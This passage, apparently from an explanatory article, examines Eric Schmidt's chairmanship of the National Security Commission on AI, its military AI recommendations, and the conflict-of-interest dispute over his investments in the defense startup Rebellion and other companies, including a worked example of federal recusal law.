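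| Faster purchasing | Larger, especially for startups | Any of them |
| Readiness goals | Larger | No particular product |
| Combining sensor data on a joint network | Larger for one kind of software | Close to Iris |
| AI for cyber defense | Larger for one kind of software | Partly Nova |
| No ban on autonomous weapons | Keeps a market open | Possibly Iris, for recognizing targets |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Closes off one use but allows early warning | None that Rebellion announced |

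The proposal for a joint network most closely matches what Rebellion sold. Its Iris software does this kind of work, and Project Overmatch, which Rebellion joined in 2024, is the Navy's part of the same effort. But many other companies, including far larger contractors, sold similar software.

Nova matches the commission's recommendations less closely. The commission mostly wanted AI that detects and responds to attacks on government networks, whereas Nova looks for weaknesses beforehand.

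Faster purchasing may have mattered more to Rebellion than either of these, because the company depended heavily on the Pentagon's buying schedule. Other defense startups also stood to gain.

### The case for moving quickly

Schmidt argues that drone swarms, missiles and cyberattacks can come faster than people can respond, so a military without AI could lose to one that has it, even if its troops and weapons were otherwise better. He also argues that the United States can't keep AI from rivals, criminals and terrorists by holding back, because much of the technology is commercial, cheap and often open-source.

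The argument also depends on preparation time, because the Pentagon would need years to hire technical staff, organize its data and change how it buys software. If it waits for proof that AI decides wars, it will start too late. On this point, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger as saying that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least.

If this is right, the United States should prepare even if it is ahead of China. A modest chance of falling behind could justify the cost, much as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. The comparison works only if preparing does not make war more likely.

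### Objections

Critics of military AI worry that if each side buys AI because it fears the other will, both may field weapons that aren't ready. The commission largely conceded this, writing that competition could push countries to deploy "new and untested systems" and leave less time for human oversight. It also wrote that faster warfare would leave less time to calm a crisis.

The commission's remedies were the nuclear pledge, talks with Russia and China, shared standards with allies, and research on verification. These were sensible, but most of them depended on rivals' cooperation, while the proposals for buying more AI did not. A government could easily buy the AI and neglect the remedies. The commission would reply that American restraint wouldn't slow China down. That may be true of a complete halt, but it is a less convincing reason to skip a few months of testing.

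The Defense Innovation Board itself described AI applications as "often brittle", meaning that they can fail when conditions change. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* wanted safeguards in place before dangerous systems became entrenched. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that AI systems meet standards for robustness and human oversight before a company can win a contract. Because an operator with less than a few seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine suggests, it also proposed a minimum time for human review, with exceptions for urgent defense.

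The commission agreed that the military needed better testing and argued that commanders wouldn't use systems they couldn't trust. But it judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that weapons were safe and lawful. That judgment looks worse now because, according to Defense One, the Pentagon cut the office that oversees the services' weapons testing by about half in May 2025. One former official was not very worried, since the services do the initial testing themselves and don't want to endanger their own troops. Still, the commission relied on safeguards that a later administration could weaken while continuing to buy AI.

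The nuclear proposal has a similar gap, because a president could make the final decision personally and still act on a mistaken warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in command systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. NSCAI expected AI to reduce this danger by checking one sensor's reading against others. Which effect is larger depends on how well the system works in a crisis, and there is no data from real nuclear wars to test it on.

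The evidence about China was the weakest part of the case. The opening letter relied on China's plans, resources and ambitions, which don't show how well its forces can use AI in combat. The commission found "little evidence" that rivals reviewed autonomous weapons as carefully as the Pentagon did, but it acknowledged that Russia and China keep any such procedures secret. Private investment is evidence against the case, at least as it concerns the overall US position. American companies put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, according to CSIS, even though the government missed the commission's research target by a wide margin.

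Defenders can answer that commercial strength is not the same as military adoption, and that slow adoption was the commission's main complaint. CSIS adds that companies tend to underinvest in early research, which public money can support. These points are fair, but they support steady investment better than the claim that America was about to lose its lead.

### Schmidt's advocacy since 2021

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project four days after NSCAI closed. The project, a private think tank that is part of his family's foundation, took on much of the commission's staff. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the project's chief executive. Work joined its board, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman for whom Congress named the fiscal 2021 defense act.

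The project continues NSCAI's work on AI and also covers other technologies. In 2023 it ran war games with the RAND Corporation, a research organization, on how commercial technology could help Taiwan resist a Chinese invasion. In early 2025 it urged the new administration to adopt a national robotics strategy, which would benefit makers of robots and drones more than a software company like Rebellion. The project has no official power, but senior officials, including a secretary of state and a national security adviser, have spoken at its events.

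Schmidt has become more cautious about competition with China in one respect. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued against a secret government crash program to build AI far more capable than humans, because China might sabotage the program or start a conflict over it. This is close to the arms-race objection, although they applied it to the most advanced AI and still favored military use of drones and AI.

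Schmidt has not softened his position on ordinary warfare. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he and Greg Grant argued that AI would be the key to victory in Ukraine and elsewhere. By then Schmidt owned a company that made drones for Ukraine. His argument matched that company's business more closely than most of NSCAI's recommendations had matched Rebellion's business.

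## The dispute over conflicts of interest

Both of Rebellion's known funding rounds took place while Schmidt chaired NSCAI, and he was also on the Defense Innovation Board during the 2019 round. Critics call this a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone's private interest could affect how they carry out a public duty. A conflict of interest can exist without anyone breaking the law.

| Date | Schmidt's public posts | Rebellion and Schmidt's private business |
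|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Becomes chair of the Defense Innovation Board | Executive chairman of Alphabet |
| March 2019 | NSCAI holds its first meeting, with Schmidt as chair | On Alphabet's board |
| June 2019 | Chairs both bodies | Leaves Alphabet's board |
| Around July 2019 | Chairs both bodies | Innovation Endeavors invests in Rebellion, and Schmidt joins its board |
| September 2020 | Leaves the Defense Innovation Board, still chairs NSCAI | On Rebellion's board |
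| November 2020 | Chairs NSCAI | Rebellion wins an Air Force award, and two of its employees join Joe Biden's transition |
| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report | On Rebellion's board |
| September 2021 | Chairs NSCAI in its last weeks | Rebellion announces its Series B at a $1.15 billion valuation |
| October 2021 | NSCAI closes | Announces the Special Competitive Studies Project |

The date of the firm's investment comes from Guyer, who wrote about Rebellion for the *American Prospect* nearly two years before his Vox article. He also described Schmidt joking about his overlapping roles at NSCAI's first public event, in November 2019. Sitting beside a Google official and the general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, Schmidt regretted that people no longer wore hats and said, "I work with and for both of them."

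### What members had to disclose

NSCAI's members were federal employees, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit over the commission's records. Schmidt was a "special government employee", a category for outside experts who work for the government for a limited number of days a year. The Pentagon puts members of its advisory boards in the same category.

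Each NSCAI member gave the commission a form listing their financial interests. Ethics officials check these forms for conflicts of interest, but the forms aren't public. The Department of Justice lists the Ethics in Government Act among the laws that let agencies withhold confidential disclosure reports from people who request government records.

When critics call an investment undisclosed, they often mean that the public did not know about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) gave an example in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI, and had reported this to the government. The public learned of the connection to his official work only later, from an October 2022 CNBC article by Eamon Javers.

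Members of Pentagon advisory boards also sign a statement promising to stay out of decisions that could affect the holdings listed on their forms. The current version, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance & Disqualification Statement* (2025), presents this as a way to deal with conflicts "before a violation occurs".

### When an adviser must step aside

The main limit is Section 208 of Title 18, a criminal law that covers special government employees as well as full-time officials. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

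- The official takes part "personally and substantially" in a government matter. Giving advice or making a recommendation is enough, according to the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*.
- It is a "particular matter", such as a contract, a claim or an investigation.
- The official knows that they have a financial interest in it. The interests of some others count as the official's own, including those of a spouse or of a company on whose board the official sits.

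Section 208 also applies to companies on whose boards an official sits, so it would have covered Schmidt's dealings with Rebellion even if he had owned no shares. In 2022, Warren said the maximum penalties were five years in prison or a civil fine of $110,107 for each violation.

Most of the difficulty is in the term "particular matter". The Office of Government Ethics (2001), which writes the detailed rules, recognizes two types. One involves specific parties, such as a contract with a named company. The other focuses on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons" without naming anyone, such as a regulation for one small industry. Broad policy that affects many different groups is not a particular matter, so officials can work on it regardless of what they own.

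### A worked example

Suppose a commissioner owns 5 percent of a private company that sells image-recognition software to the Pentagon. The commission votes on whether the government should spend $32 billion a year on AI research. Investors expect some of the money to reach companies like this one, so its valuation rises by $10 million and the commissioner gains $500,000 on paper.

Section 208 probably would not stop the commissioner from voting. The money would go to universities, laboratories and companies of many kinds, so the vote would concern broad policy. A handout from the Office of Government Ethics lists a "decision to allocate additional resources" as an ordinary matter rather than a particular one.

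If the Pentagon instead asked the commission whether to give the company a specific contract that would add $1 million to its valuation, the commissioner would gain only $50,000, a tenth as much, but would have to step aside. A contract with a named company is a particular matter, and voting on advice about it counts as taking part.

The commissioner would also have to step aside from a vote on subsidizing the five companies that make this software for warships, even if the proposal named none of them, because five companies are a small and identifiable class.

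The test therefore depends much more on how narrow a decision is than on how much the official gains. Most of NSCAI's recommendations were broad, like the spending target. Its proposal for a joint sensor network, the one closest to Rebellion's Iris, is a harder case, but it was probably broad policy too, because so many contractors could have worked on the network. Schmidt could have gained from all of this advice without violating Section 208.

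### How waivers work

An official with a conflict can sell the investment, step aside or ask for a waiver. To grant a waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee, the agency must certify that its need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, according to LegalFix's *§ 2640.302*. It decides this person by person. Committee members can also use certain standing exemptions, according to *Special Government Employees*, a page from the Office of Government Ethics.

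Defense advisers have needed conflict-of-interest waivers before. The Knight Institute's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws* reproduces a legal opinion about an earlier presidential commission on nuclear forces. The commission's members needed waivers to work on particular matters that affected them or their employers, and the president's counsel could grant those waivers.

The advisory committee waiver applies only to committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which also requires open meetings. In the lawsuit over NSCAI's records, the government denied that the commission was such a committee, and the court did not reject that position until June 2020. It is unclear whether anyone considered this waiver for Schmidt when the firm invested in Rebellion a year earlier.

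Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received any waivers, and whether it had told him to sell the Beacon investment or recuse himself from matters affecting it. She also asked whether it knew about Innovation Endeavors' investments in military contractors. She requested answers by January 17, 2023, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon replied. Without its answers, outsiders can't tell whether Schmidt recused himself from anything.

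### EPIC's lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that wants binding limits on AI, did the most to open NSCAI's records. According to EPIC, the commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 without public notice. EPIC requested the commission's records and access to its meetings, then sued in September 2019.

The government first argued that NSCAI wasn't an "agency" and so did not have to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019. The government then argued that, because NSCAI was an agency, the open-meetings law could not apply to it. McFadden rejected that too and ordered the commission to announce its meetings, hold them in public and make its records available.

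The records included emails from Schmidt and other commissioners who worked in the technology industry. They also showed that Schmidt's disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no longer than a dozen pages, according to EPIC (2021). NSCAI withheld the form itself.

In its November 2020 letter to EPIC, NSCAI (2020) listed 17 records that it was withholding in full, totaling 155 pages. If these were all disclosure forms, the other 16 averaged about seven pages. That fits Guyer's report that most commissioners' forms had 7 to 11 pages.

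The length of Schmidt's form is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a billionaire with several investment funds would have a long form even if few of his holdings involved AI. The length does mean that ethics officials had far more to check for him than for anyone else, and that the public had no way to check their work.

### Rebellion and the Biden transition

After the November 2020 election, Biden's transition team announced the people who would review each government agency before he took office. Two came from Rebellion, the same number as from Amazon and one more than from Google. Guyer reported that Victor Garcia helped with the Defense Department's transition, and David Holmes with those of the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. David Recordon, an early adviser to Rebellion, became a director of technology in the White House.

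Guyer interviewed industry figures and watchdog groups, and obtained Rebellion's pitch to investors. He also found that in 2020 the company paid for a task force at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that urged wider use of machine learning in intelligence work. The task force's co-chair, Avril Haines, became Biden's director of national intelligence. Biden chose Kathleen Hicks, a senior adviser to the task force, for the second-highest post at the Pentagon. The think tank defended the independence of its scholars.

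Some of the people Guyer quoted had interests of their own. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, found it odd that such a young startup had two people on the transition. But Oracle also sold technology to the government, and its chief executive, Safra Catz, sat on NSCAI with Schmidt. Luther Lowe, who called the appointments "eyebrow-raising", ran public policy at Yelp, a longtime critic of Google.

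These ties suggest that Rebellion had unusually good access for its size. They are much weaker evidence of any role by Schmidt, because Guyer did not report that Schmidt had arranged the appointments, and Rebellion's founders and staff had their own contacts from years in government. Schmidt declined to speak to Guyer, and Rebellion would not comment on the record.

### Counting Schmidt's AI investments

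Critics often cite a figure of at least 57 investments in AI companies during Schmidt's time at NSCAI. The Bull Moose Project took this figure from Crunchbase, a database of startup investments, for its report *Eric Schmidt Inc*. The group is a nonprofit that promotes "America First" leaders and policies, according to the Sherbrooke Record, so the criticism comes from the right as well as from Democrats like Warren.

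The number is less precise than it looks. The Bull Moose Project attributes the investments to Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors, while PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* includes other funds in which he had a stake. His share of the profit could differ greatly between investments. The category of AI companies is also broad and would include a freight business like Beacon, which had little to gain from military spending.

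Companies with government contracts are more relevant, and the Bull Moose Project counted at least 12 with federal support among Schmidt's more recent investments. One was Astra, a rocket company backed by Innovation Endeavors. In October 2020 it won a place in AFWERX, an Air Force startup program that Schmidt had publicly supported. Another was Duality Technologies, an encryption company that DARPA selected for a project in March 2021, while Schmidt still chaired NSCAI.

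The report needs checking against other sources. It places Schmidt's NSCAI chairmanship after his time at the Defense Innovation Board, although the two overlapped by more than a year.

### Schmidt's investments and meetings in China

The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024, used tax filings, flight records and emails obtained through an information request. The tax filings showed that in 2019 a nonprofit controlled by Schmidt and his wife put almost $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital. Hillhouse, a Chinese private equity group, has invested in many Chinese AI companies.

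This investment seems unlikely to explain Schmidt's advice. He was urging the United States to compete harder with China, which would tend to hurt Chinese AI companies. NSCAI's final report used Hillhouse, a "$60 billion behemoth", as an example of what the West had to compete with. The money also belonged to a nonprofit, so any gain would not have gone directly to Schmidt. The finding is better evidence that Schmidt was inconsistent than that he gave the advice for profit.

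In the emails, an employee of Schmidt Futures asked NSCAI staff in September 2019 for help finding people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" in China. A research director at the commission was "happy to help out". Special government employees may not use government staff for private purposes, so this could have violated a rule unrelated to Section 208. The emails do not show what help the staff gave, and the names of the people assigned follow-up tasks are blacked out.

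Schmidt's think tank declined to comment, and Schmidt Futures did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project.

### Whether Schmidt had a conflict

Schmidt had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because he stood to gain from the military AI purchases he was recommending. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Guyer that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to want rapid adoption.

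Schmidt's defenders can point out that the government knowingly appointed people from industry, including the commissioners from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024), from the DoD Standards of Conduct Office, acknowledges that many of the Pentagon's advisers "retain ties to defense industries". A commission without such people would have known less about AI.

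This is a good reason to tolerate some conflicts, but it doesn't remove them. It also applies better to the other executives than to Schmidt, because people could allow for Catz's well-known job at Oracle, but nobody outside government could see all of Schmidt's holdings. Rebellion was a partial exception, because Schmidt's board seat was public and the company's website linked his photo to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board's site.

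Robert Work, NSCAI's vice chair, gave Guyer another defense, saying that members watched for conflicts at meetings and made sure that discussions "do not veer into improper discussions of particular commercial interests". This is roughly what Section 208 requires, but it would not have prevented a member from benefiting from broad policy, which was most of the commission's work.

No court or ethics office is known to have found that Schmidt broke the law. Warren called his conflict "clear", but she did not accuse him of a crime in her letter, in which she suggested that the Pentagon might have failed to enforce the rules. She was also promoting a bill that would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information about their advisers.

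### Whether the conflict changed the advice

The evidence in this dispute is mostly circumstantial. Winters (2022) made EPIC's case in *Playing Both Sides* by comparing Schmidt's investments with NSCAI's recommendations. The commission wanted far more money for AI and proposed few binding limits on its use, which is what an investor in AI companies would want. But many people with no such investments wanted the same things, often because they worried about China.

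Schmidt's earlier record also counts against the idea that Rebellion changed his views. General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, told Guyer that Schmidt was already pressing the defense secretary on AI under President Obama, years before Rebellion existed. But Schmidt had another interest at the time, a large stake in Google's parent company. He has said he had no part in Google winning its Project Maven work.

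The commission approved its final report unanimously. This is less reassuring because some members had worked for technology companies that also stood to gain from its advice, though others came from universities, government laboratories and the Pentagon. Some of the report's proposals, such as risk assessments and an independent auditor, could raise costs for AI companies.

The closest link between the text of NSCAI's final report and a company tied to Schmidt involves Covariant, which makes AI for robots. The Bull Moose Project found that the report named Covariant among companies that could win an important software market. Schmidt had an indirect interest in Covariant as an investor in Radical Ventures, which had backed it. The Bull Moose Project offered no evidence that he had asked for the company to be named.

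Better evidence would be a draft changed at Schmidt's request, or an email connecting a recommendation to one of his companies. EPIC obtained many of his emails and drew attention to his closeness to members of Congress, but did not report any email that made such a connection. The released emails were incomplete, so the lack of such a report counts only modestly in his favor.

### Whether Rebellion gained contracts from it

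Warren, citing the news site Protocol, wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million for work on its Advanced Battle Management System, a network for sharing battlefield data. The figure is a ceiling on possible orders, and Rebellion's known military contracts came to a tiny fraction of it.

The award also came in November 2020, before Biden took office, so his appointees could not have been responsible for it. They could have helped Rebellion later, but its sales stayed well below its own forecasts.

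The most direct link between Schmidt's public work and a Rebellion contract is the Pentagon's AI center, which the Defense Innovation Board had promoted and which later hired Rebellion. Shanahan called Schmidt "a mentor to us". Officials might have viewed a company favorably because their mentor was on its board, even if Schmidt never mentioned it to them. But the Pentagon reportedly ended the contract after a failed experiment, which it would not have done if it had been determined to favor Rebellion.

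Rebellion had ways to win business besides its connection to Schmidt. In its pitch to investors, the company promoted its founders' knowledge of the Pentagon, and it hired Bob Daigle, who had run the office that evaluates the costs of Pentagon programs. Former Defense Secretary Ash Carter, who had brought Schmidt onto the Defense Innovation Board, also advised the company. Because of these other connections, it would be hard to attribute any one contract to Schmidt without testimony from the officials who awarded it.
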